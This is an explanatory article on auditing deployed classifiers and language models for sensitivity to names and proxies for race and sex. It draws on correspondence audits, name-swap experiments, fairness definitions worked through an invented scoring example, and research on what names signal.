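# Auditing deployed classifiers for sensitivity to names and protected-attribute proxies

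## Classifiers, protected attributes and the audits that test for discrimination

Employers, lenders and hospitals use software to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to and whom to treat first. An audit for discrimination checks whether such software gives people different answers because of their race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. In the simplest kind, the auditor changes only the name on an application and compares the two decisions.

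Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI language model (a program that answers text with text). They told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and an invented candidate, and asked it to answer with one word, yes for a phone interview or no for a rejection. They then resubmitted the candidate with the same schooling, work history, age and sex but a different name, so that each pair had one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name. In 953 of 24,024 pairs, the White name got a yes and the Black name a no. In 443 pairs, the reverse happened. Both names got the same answer in the remaining 94 percent or so, and the net advantage for White names was 2.1 percentage points. They set the model to give its most probable answer every time, so chance should account for little of these differences.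 Newer models in the same audit showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names.

### Scores, thresholds and proxies

GPT-3.5-turbo served here as a classifier, a system that assigns a case to a category or gives it a score that becomes a decision. Most classifiers in hiring are narrower than a language model. The vendor pymetrics, for example, had applicants play short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and appetite for risk. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in that role from that of random people in its database. The model gave every new applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above the threshold, or cut-off, of 0.5 became "recommend", and a score below it became "do not recommend". In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained four years of the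 company's records and treated "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

The threshold affects whether an auditor who sees only decisions can detect a change in score. If the threshold is 0.50 and a change of name lowers a score from 0.70 to 0.66, the decision stays the same and the auditor will find nothing. An equal drop from 0.52 to 0.48 ends the application. Some pymetrics clients preferred three or five tiers to two, which adds thresholds where a small shift in score can harm an applicant.

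A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that certain decisions may not legally depend on. In US employment the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A proxy is another input that carries information about a protected attribute, such as a name, postcode, dialect or college. The profiles that Gao and colleagues submitted had no field for race and indicated it only through the name. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers still shifted with the name, so leaving race off the form does not stop it from affecting a classifier's output.

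Gao and colleagues had black-box access, meaning they could submit inputs and see outputs but could not see the model's internals or training data. This is enough for a name-swap test, which runs the same input under different names and compares the outputs.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and audits of software have inherited both concepts. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. In 2019 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, brought a case against Sactacular Holdings, an adult retail chain. Employees at two of its stores had allegedly told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. The alleged rule is disparate treatment rather than disparate impact because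 it explicitly refers to a protected attribute. Employers seldom announce such a rule, but an investigator can also infer a discriminatory motive from the difference in treatment itself. On this basis, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) argue in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* that an employer engages in disparate treatment if its decision to contact an applicant depends on the race the applicant's name suggests. They are less sure that experimental statistics alone would win such a case.

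Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), but allowed employers to keep a practice if they can show that it is a business necessity. A gap between groups therefore raises the legal question but does not settle it. In 2019, the EEOC sued the trucking company Schuster over a physical abilities test for job applicants, which it alleged had a disparate impact on women. Such a claim can arise even when men and women take the same test with the same pass mark. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that a presidential order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop using the doctrine in enforcement.

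### The audits of human employers

Name-based audits predate software classifiers. Economists could not determine from ordinary employment data whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record. Two workers who look alike to a researcher may therefore look quite different to an employer. From about 1970, British researchers avoided this problem by mailing employers matched written applications. American researchers tried sending pairs of actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same job. But the actors were expensive and knew the study's purpose, and coaching could not make them identical.

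*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known correspondence audit, a field experiment that sends decision-makers matched fictitious applications differing in a cue, which is whatever the auditor uses to signal a person's group. Bertrand and Mullainathan used first names as cues. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to choose names much more common among one race than the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many of the people asked did not associate them with Black people, although both names were distinctively Black in the birth records.

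Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned a White name to one of each pair and a Black name to the other. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black names. They estimated that a White name increased callbacks by as much as eight additional years of experience did. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names.

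Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap in callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that whether race caused it is a slightly different question. Some employers may not notice a name or may not read it as intended, and many Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name. The study also measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. Four résumés per advertisement reveal almost nothing about any particular employer, especially since 83 percent of advertisements produced no callbacks.

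Kline and colleagues designed their experiment to address that last problem. They picked 108 very large US companies and applied to as many as 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. Each job received up to eight applications, in pairs of one White and one Black name. They sent about 83,000 applications between October 2019 and April 2021. Employers tried to contact 25.1 percent of the applicants with White names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The rate for White names was therefore 9 percent higher, compared with 50 percent higher in the 2004 study. The gap in percentage points shrank much less, from 3.2 to 2.1. Much of the change in the ratio comes from a contact rate nearly three times as high, and the two studies sampled very different employers, so the results do not show a fivefold fall in discrimination.

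The variation between firms is the more useful finding for an auditor. Sampling error would make the measured gaps vary even if every firm behaved identically, so Kline and colleagues subtracted the variance it would produce. The remaining standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was practically zero, but the standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pooled all 108 firms would have missed sex discrimination at many of them.

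Kline and colleagues could identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black names while expecting no more than about one of the 23 to be wrongly identified. The other 85 may also discriminate, since the data were compatible with every firm in the study favouring White names at least slightly. For most firms, even a thousand applications were too few to settle the question. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) later published the names and grades of 97 of the companies. The average gap in contact rates was 24 percent for the two firms with the worst grade and 3 percent for the fourteen with the best. Kline, Rose and Walters add that none of this amounts to a legal finding.

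### When the decision-maker is software

It is hard to say how much of this was already due to software. Of the 108 companies, 83 took applications through an outside hiring platform. Contact gaps differed little between platforms, and Kline and colleagues concluded that screening algorithms probably did not drive the differences between firms. That seems reasonable, but the experiment recorded only whether an employer made contact, so it could not show whether a person or a program had turned an applicant down. The platform that hosts an application form also may not be the system that scores the application.

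An auditor who can query the software directly can learn much more than one who has to test recruiters. A recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so Kline and colleagues had to vary the work histories and leave a day or two between pairs. Their data can therefore show discrimination only on average, not in any single rejection. Software accepts identical input repeatedly, so the auditor can change only the name and compare decisions case by case. The auditor can also resubmit an unchanged input to learn how often the answer varies by itself. Software audits are also easier to run at scale. Gao and colleagues put some 670,000 applications through fourteen models for the racial comparison alone, about eight times what Kline and colleagues sent out in a year and a half. Other researchers have applied the same design to medicine. One such study, *Do Large Language Models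 Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), traces the design back to the résumé experiments.

A correspondence audit tests a real employer's hiring process, whatever that consists of, but Gao and colleagues tested models using an instruction they wrote themselves and candidates laid out as tidy data files. Their result applies to an employer's screening tool only to the extent that the tool uses the same model in a similar way, which an outsider usually cannot find out.

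The other big change is that one model may serve many employers. The pymetrics records cover 156 employers, and 42 of the company's models screened applicants for more than one of them, so an applicant rejected by one was also rejected by the next. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten, more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues did not find this pattern in the data of Kline and colleagues, where rejections fell about as they would if each employer had decided independently. They also ran every applicant's stored game results through every pymetrics model, a test no one can run with human recruiters. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model, though many had received no recommendations.

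A single audit matters more when many employers rely on the same model, because any fault it misses can affect all of them. A proposed class action filed in 2023 accuses Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, of discrimination through its screening tools. Judge Rita Lin let a claim on behalf of applicants over 40 go forward collectively, reasoning that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. In June 2026 she refused most of Workday's request to throw out later amendments to the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

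### Three questions

"Is this classifier discriminatory?" is too vague to test. An auditor has to pick something narrower, and there are three main candidates.

A name-swap test changes only the name in an input and checks whether the classifier's output changes. It is therefore most relevant to disparate treatment, and it needs no data on real applicants.

A classifier's output may also depend on proxies other than names. Deleting the name from a résumé leaves the postcode, the college, the softball team and the applicant's way of writing. The auditor has to work out which inputs carry information about the protected attribute. Some of these inputs also carry information relevant to the job, which names mostly don't. A college, for example, may reveal something about both an applicant's race and their training, so a change in score when the college changes is not by itself evidence of discrimination.

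To test whether outcomes differ between groups, the auditor compares selection rates among actual applicants, meaning the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. This is the usual starting point for a claim of disparate impact, and US agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for when a gap is large enough to investigate. The comparison requires records of who applied and which group they belonged to, but in the pymetrics data only 40 percent of applicants had reported their race.

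A system can have adverse impact without using names. The pymetrics models scored game play, so there was no name to swap, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions with enough data to check. A screener could also select men and women at the same rate while names still decide individual cases, if it favours men's names on some résumés and women's names on others.

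Which question auditors ask often depends on the access they have. An auditor with black-box access can test the effect of swapping names and postcodes, but cannot learn from those tests who actually applies or how they fare. A regulator with a table of outcomes can easily compute selection rates, but cannot tell from the table alone whether a gap was produced by names, another proxy or a real difference in qualifications.

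## What it means for an output to depend on a protected attribute

Sensitivity to a name is only one way an output can depend on a protected attribute. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of this dependence, and a classifier can satisfy one while badly failing another. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that the causal idea of discrimination behind correspondence audits appears in many of these definitions and in US law.

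An invented classifier makes the differences easier to see. The protected attribute A equals 0 or 1. Each applicant has a postcode index P = 2A + U, where U is everything else that affects where the person lives. The applicant's name gives a signal N = A, so it reveals the group perfectly. The classifier computes a score S = 50 + 5P + 3N, and higher scores are better. An applicant in group 0 with U = 4 has a postcode index of 4, a name signal of 0 and a score of 70.

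### Leaving the attribute out

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness through unawareness as making decisions without explicitly using any protected attribute. The invented classifier meets this definition because its formula contains P and N but not A, so no score would change if an employer deleted A from every application. But substituting the equations for P and N into the formula gives S = 50 + 13A + 5U, so people in group 1 score 13 points more than people in group 0 with the same U.

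Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call such hidden information a redundant encoding. They doubt, for example, that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile would hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends.

Ignoring the attribute can create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. A car insurer that ignores race will charge more for red cars and so overcharge members of that race. Knowing each customer's race lets the insurer adjust for the part of the preference for red cars that race explains and charge only for aggressive driving.

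### Changing one input

An input swap changes one part of the input and leaves the rest alone. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define invariance under such swaps for software that scores text. Let f(x) be the score of text x, and let x′ be any version of x with one identity term exchanged for another. The classifier passes if, for every text and every permitted swap,

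|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. They applied the idea to a classifier that estimates whether an online comment is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent.

In the invented example, swapping only the name raises the applicant's score from 70 to 73. The classifier passes if the tolerance is 3 points and fails if it is 2.

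Passing a test shows only that a classifier is insensitive to the cues in that test. Garg and colleagues trained one version of their classifier with a single neutral marker in place of 35 identity terms, so swapping those terms could not affect the score. But swapping identity terms outside that list still changed the scores of non-toxic comments by an average of 0.090 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.091 for the original classifier.

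### Similar people, similar outputs

Dwork and colleagues start from pairs of people instead of pairs of inputs. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose of the decision get similar outputs. Formally, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the classifier gives person x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The metric d measures how different two people are with respect to the task.

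Suppose an applicant's score is their percentage chance of an interview. The applicant in group 0 has a 70 percent chance, and an applicant in group 1 with the same U has an 83 percent chance, so D is 0.13. If the metric depends only on U, d is 0 for these two people and the classifier fails. If the metric counts postcode as relevant to the job and places them at least 0.13 apart, this pair passes.

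The answer therefore depends mostly on the choice of metric. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of definitions, describes individual fairness as a generalisation of a stricter criterion called causal discrimination. If the metric puts zero distance between two applications that differ only in name, the definition becomes a name-swap test that tolerates no difference in output. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and expect that a regulator or civil rights organisation would often propose it. They also admit that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is one of the hardest parts of their approach. A classifier that gives everyone the same odds passes under any metric, so passing is not evidence that a classifier makes good decisions.

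### Changing the attribute and everything it causes

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's output would have been the same had their protected attribute been different, with everything the attribute causes changing too. Kusner and colleagues write this as

Pr(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible output y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ is the classifier's output, and X is what else the auditor can observe about the person. The arrow means setting A to a value and letting the consequences follow. Both sides use the same evidence, namely the person's real features x and real group a, so the comparison is between two versions of one person rather than between two people.

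The calculation needs a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its causes. It then takes three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to infer the background factors. For the applicant in group 0 with a postcode index of 4, U = P − 2A = 4.
2. Action: replace the person's value of A with the other one, so that A = 1.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that follows from A while keeping U at 4. The postcode index becomes 6, the name signal becomes 1 and the score becomes 83.

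| Version of the applicant | A | U | P | N | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 70 |
| Only the name swapped | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 73 |
| Full counterfactual | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 83 |

Swapping the name changes the score by 3 of the 13 points. If the cut-off were 75, the swap would not change the decision, although the applicant would have passed as a member of the other group.

A counterfactually fair classifier could use the score 50 + 5(P − 2A), which equals 50 + 5U. This formula needs A as an input, so it violates unawareness. It would also fail a swap test that changed A from 0 to 1 but left the postcode alone, because the applicant's score would drop by 10 points. Kusner and colleagues explain that this comparison is misleading because a person with the same postcode in the other group must have a different U, so the auditor has compared two different people. Passing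 or failing a swap test therefore doesn't establish whether a classifier is counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on survey data about 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance test scores. They believed that race and sex affected both predictors, so they could not use either predictor directly. One of their fair models used only the part of each predictor that race and sex did not explain. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that omitted race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. Under the causal model they assumed, changing a student's race still shifted the predictions of the model that omitted race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because sex barely affected grades or test scores in the causal model.

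The main weakness of counterfactual fairness is its reliance on the causal model. Kusner and colleagues say that even experiments on every variable could not generally confirm the equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. An auditor can measure the 3 points by running the classifier twice. The other 10 depend on the assumption that group membership adds exactly 2 to the postcode index, which is true here only because the example was built that way.

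### Choosing which routes count

Some people would object to the effect of the name but not of the postcode, perhaps because the job requires living nearby. Path-specific fairness allows for this distinction by treating only some causal routes from the attribute to the decision as unfair.

The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if applicants control their choice of department, its effect on admission is acceptable. Only an effect of sex that bypasses that choice would then be unfair.

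Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a formal version. The auditor changes the attribute along the unfair routes, called Π, and leaves it at its real value along all the others. The decision rule is fair if

E[D(Π, A, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

D is the decision, and D(Π, A, a′) is the decision after the partial change. The auditor chooses a set of characteristics, W, and the average decision among people who share those characteristics must be the same before and after the change. If W includes every observed feature and Π includes every route, this requirement is Nilforoshan and colleagues' version of counterfactual fairness, which compares average decisions.

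In the invented classifier, the route through the postcode contributes 10 points and the route through the name contributes 3. A name-swap test measures only the 3 points, which is the right quantity if only the name route is unfair but misses most of the problem if both routes are. The two effects add because the formula is linear. If the classifier also multiplied P by N, the effect of a name would vary with the postcode, and an auditor would have to test names in many postcodes.

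No dataset can show which causal routes from a protected attribute to an output are unfair. Kusner and colleagues base their view of the Berkeley admissions case on the judgment that an applicant's free will in choosing a department overrides any cultural conditions that shaped the choice. Someone who gives those conditions more weight will disagree.

### When the output should change

Sometimes a classifier should respond to a protected attribute. Sudden pain low in the abdomen may mean an ectopic pregnancy in a woman of 25 but not in a man, so a triage system that gave both patients the same advice would be dangerous, even though it would pass a swap test. A system that gave the right advice would fail both the swap test and counterfactual fairness, and under unawareness it could not use the patient's sex.

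Individual fairness can permit the difference if its metric counts these two patients as dissimilar. Dwork and colleagues thought a cardiology project called AALIM might offer a starting point for a medical metric. It matched patients by heart sounds, ultrasound videos, electrocardiograms and doctors' reports so that a doctor could see what colleagues had concluded about similar cases, but it did not yet supply the distances that their definition needs. Path-specific fairness can also permit the difference if the auditor accepts that sex may affect the output through the possibility of pregnancy. Neither argument justifies the same system giving a woman weaker pain relief than a man for the same broken wrist. An auditor has to decide for each kind of case whether sex is relevant, preferably before seeing the results.

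Swapping the identity term in a comment sometimes changes the comment's meaning. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

Forcing equal scores on these pairs causes errors. Garg and colleagues trained a version of the classifier with a strong penalty for scoring swapped comments differently. The toxicity score for "Some people are gay" fell from 98 to 14 percent, as intended. But among toxic comments containing identity terms, the new version missed 83 that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The new version caught only 20 that the original had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual. A standard measure of overall accuracy barely changed, so an auditor who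 checked only that measure would not have noticed the additional misses.

They also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where a difference in score is less often justified. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned to treat the identity terms as nearly interchangeable everywhere. This suggests that it is hard to teach a classifier to ignore a word in only the appropriate comments. Sorting by toxicity also doesn't always identify which pairs are asymmetric, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

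### What enforcing the causal definitions costs

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college that adopts a causal definition of fairness as a rule for admissions. Its 100,000 applicants came from two racial groups, one of which had fewer educational opportunities and so lower average preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score, had a limited number of places, and valued both graduation and diversity. For every causal definition they tried, some other policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class than the best policy that satisfied the definition. Counterfactual fairness required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of test score.

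Counterfactual fairness leads to a lottery because it requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across all the people the applicant might have been in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, this average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum chance. If that applicant might have had any test score, everyone in the other group must therefore have the maximum chance. The same argument, starting from the other group, shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have it too.

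Their theorem requires that there be finitely many applicant profiles, all of which actually occur, and that the fairness rule compare people with identical profiles. It also requires that a person could have had any profile in the other group that matches their own on the features race doesn't affect. Decisions can then depend only on those unaffected features. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, it could admit people by age but not by test score.

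This result doesn't apply to the invented classifier because group membership shifts everyone's postcode index by exactly 2. An employer could require 70 points from group 0 and 83 from group 1, which is the same as requiring a U of at least 4 from everyone. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare, since race probably affects different people's test scores by different amounts.

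A second theorem covers rules that need not lead to a lottery. It assumes that decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, though they may value diversity differently. It also assumes that applicants' value varies smoothly, without large clusters at a single value, and that each group can include some applicants worth admitting. For path-specific fairness, W must have finitely many values, at least two of which can occur in every group. Then for almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that all of these decision-makers would prefer. A similar result holds for two definitions that compare applicants by how they would fare if admitted.

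Here, "prefer" refers to decision-makers' preferences about who is admitted, so the theorem leaves out anyone who would accept fewer graduates or less diversity to remove the influence of race. The theorem also concerns designing policies rather than measuring them, so an auditor can estimate and report a 13-point counterfactual gap without recommending that anyone force it to zero.

### Whether race can change on its own

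The causal definitions assume that we can imagine the same person with a different race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is a mistake for race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wore white make-up to find out how New York treats white men. Correspondence audits do something similar with names, so the experiment is feasible, and the objection concerns what it changes.

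Causal reasoning requires us to change race and leave the rest of the person as it was before we can attribute a difference in outcome to race. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) call the underlying assumption modularity, meaning that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism, which we can alter without disturbing the others. Defenders of causal models largely accept this description.

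The next premise is that race is a social status rather than a physical trait. On this view, slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories of the United States, and unequal institutions still help define them. Kohler-Hausmann notes that most academics and judges say they accept some version of this view. She argues that people who reject it cannot explain why racial discrimination is a distinctive wrong rather than ordinary unfairness or inefficiency.

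Being part of something is also different from being caused by it. August is part of summer, but neither causes the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of Catholicism, which consists partly of Sunday Mass and beliefs about the Pope. If all Catholics started attending synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would mean something else. A causal diagram with separate arrows from "Catholic" to each practice would wrongly imply that the rest of the religion stayed the same.

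The last premise is that many supposed effects of race and sex are really parts of them. In the Berkeley diagram, choice of department is an effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, so a world without it would have a different category of sex. If all this is right, "the same applicant with another race" is ill defined. If we hold schooling and neighbourhood fixed, we change only the outward signs of race, but if we let them vary, it is unclear in what sense the applicant is still the same.

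The argument depends most on its last premise, which has the least support. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no test for which features are part of a category, so it is unclear whether a postcode would qualify. They also grant that individual Catholics skip Mass, and that we can describe such a person to a decision-maker and observe the response. Their claim is about the category in society as a whole. Kusner and colleagues defend talk of changing race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not.

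Path-specific methods can count the effects of segregated housing or unequal schools as discrimination, so they may seem to answer the objection. In an essay for Phenomenal World (2019), Hu allows that this might work in theory but points out that the logic is the same, because the analyst still switches race at the top of a diagram and follows the effects down.

In an earlier essay, *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu asks why auditors compare Greg with Jamal and not Katie with Claire. An employer who preferred Katies to Claires would be irrational, but few people would call that preference racial discrimination. The comparison between Greg and Jamal matters because of what the names represent in American society. This seems right, and it means that to establish discrimination, an auditor needs both a change in output and a reason why the particular cue should not matter.

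The usual reply to the constructivist objection is that an audit manipulates a signal of race rather than race itself. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that studying a decision-maker's perception of race, such as from the name on a job application, can sometimes avoid the difficulty. The reply is especially strong for software because the auditor changes a few characters and leaves the rest identical, so the 3-point difference is a fact about the classifier regardless of what race is. Garg and colleagues likewise stress that they altered words in comments, not anyone's identity.

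But anyone who gives this reply can no longer claim to measure race's full effect on a person's score, including the 10 points that come through the postcode. The reply also doesn't settle what the signal conveys. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which distinctively Black names also prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher could treat those beliefs as a contaminant and try to eliminate them, or as part of perceiving race. In the second case, stating both applicants' class would remove some of the effect under study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers often make this choice according to an unstated view of what equal treatment requires, then present the result as a neutral measurement of disparate treatment.

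They conclude that researchers should state and defend these assumptions, not that testing for discrimination is impossible. An auditor needs very few of them to report that changing the name moved the score by 3 points, but has to explain what information the name gave the classifier before attributing those 3 points to race.

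## What a name tells a classifier

Unlike the name in the invented example, real names identify an applicant's group imperfectly and also reveal other information. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, examined births in New York State from 1994 to 2012. Only 18.9 percent of Black children had a first name more common among children of Black mothers than among children of White mothers. Auditors have repeatedly used Jamal, Leroy and Keisha for Black applicants, but only 80 percent of the Jamals, 61 percent of the Leroys and 56 percent of the Keishas had Black mothers.

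### How often people read the intended race

An audit of human decision-makers depends on what readers infer from a name, because employers don't consult birth records. Gaddis asked 7,881 online workers in the United States which race they associated with various names. They read the Black first names as Black 75 percent of the time. A surname common among Black Americans, such as Washington, raised this to 82.5 percent, and a typically White surname, such as Becker, lowered it to 66.5 percent. Respondents read White first names as White 87 percent of the time when they saw no surname.

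Recognition also depended on social class. Respondents gave the intended answer 92 percent of the time for the quarter of Black names given by the least educated mothers, but only 60 percent of the time for the quarter given by the most educated. An auditor could easily miss the class difference between names such as DaQuan and Jabari. About 92 percent of the children with either name had Black mothers, but 13 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57 percent of the Jabaris'.

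If some readers don't recognize the race a name is meant to signal, an audit will tend to understate discrimination. Gaddis points to three audits of for-profit college credentials that ran at about the same time, in many of the same cities, and reached quite different results on race. One, which paired generic or White first names with Black surnames, found no racial discrimination. The audits also differed in other ways, so the names may not explain the different results. Gaddis found 89 correspondence audits that signalled race by name, and fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. More than a third had reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular list published in 2005.

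Readers also differ in how accurately they infer race from names. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes surveys in which people identified the intended race 85 percent of the time for names from their own group and 71 percent of the time for names from other groups.

### What else a name conveys

Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected more than 150,000 judgements of 1,000 full names. Respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. Telling respondents that someone had an Ivy League degree considerably narrowed the gap in perceived class between Black and White names but did not close it. Readers may therefore infer different social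 backgrounds from résumés that list the same degree under different names. However, the surveys asked people directly about class, which a busy recruiter may never think about.

Names also convey age. Participants in Johfre's *What Age Is in a Name?* (2020) guessed, on average, that a person named Deloris was 67 years old and one named Cayden was 16. They thought people with the Black names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment were significantly younger than people with the White names, although both sets came from birth records of the same years. None of the study's 228 names suggested a person who was both old and Black. Johfre found only a weak class signal when participants guessed how educated the person's parents were, so the strength of that signal probably depends on how researchers ask about class.

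Lists of "Black" and "White" names can also mix in religion and national origin. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) prints the three published lists it drew on. One has Avrohom and Yitzchok among its White men and Mamadou among its Black men. Another has Mohammad and Ahmad among its Black men. If a classifier penalised Muslim names regardless of race, an auditor using the second list could mistake that for a penalty on Black names. Names can suggest immigration status too. In the 2023 surveys, respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think a person was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic than if it was White.

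*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) presents a public database that helps researchers see how perceptions of names differ before choosing which to use. It covers the perceived race of 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and rates 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so no single name can represent its group.

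### Rare names and split names

Unlike human readers, language models read text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common names are often single tokens, while rarer ones take several. Because White names and male names are more often single tokens, a model that merely handled multi-token names differently would appear to respond to race and sex.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the two effects in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They sorted 686 first names by race, gender and number of tokens, then inserted them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should make no difference. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With Nichelle in the question, for example, it chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. This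 gave each name a profile of 736 such rates.

They then tested whether a simple procedure could use the profiles to identify which of two sets a name belonged to. If names made no difference, it would be right about half the time. It perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token White women's names, so token count could not explain that difference. It also separated names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens, so race and token count both mattered.

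The results were weaker for two other models of the period, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names differently. Nancy is one token in BERT but becomes "N" and "ancy" in the other two, so names with the same number of tokens in one model may have different numbers in another. All three models are now long out of date. The profiles also show only that the model handled two sets of names differently, not which set it treated worse.

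Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, controlled for rarity by testing eight recent models with ten surnames from Chile's elite, ten common Chilean surnames and ten rare ones with no particular status. Given only a surname, each model divided 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. All eight gave more points to high-status options for the elite surnames than for the rare ones, so rarity alone cannot explain the association.

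But the association hardly affected decisions. Abdullah X had the models score identical applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid under different surnames. In five models, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. Gemini 3.6 Flash had given elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet its application scores barely differed between the two groups. A model's associations with a name may therefore not affect its decisions, at least when an application contains plenty of relevant evidence, so testing for associations is no substitute for testing decisions.

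One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored applications lower when they included any kind of surname. Compared with the same application without a name, it deducted 2.7 points for an elite surname, 3.3 for a common one and 5.8 for a rare one. The figure for rare surnames comes from fewer tests and may be less reliable. If it is accurate, an auditor who compared rare names from one group with common names from another could find a score gap caused by the rarity of the names rather than by the group.

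### Names are not demographic categories

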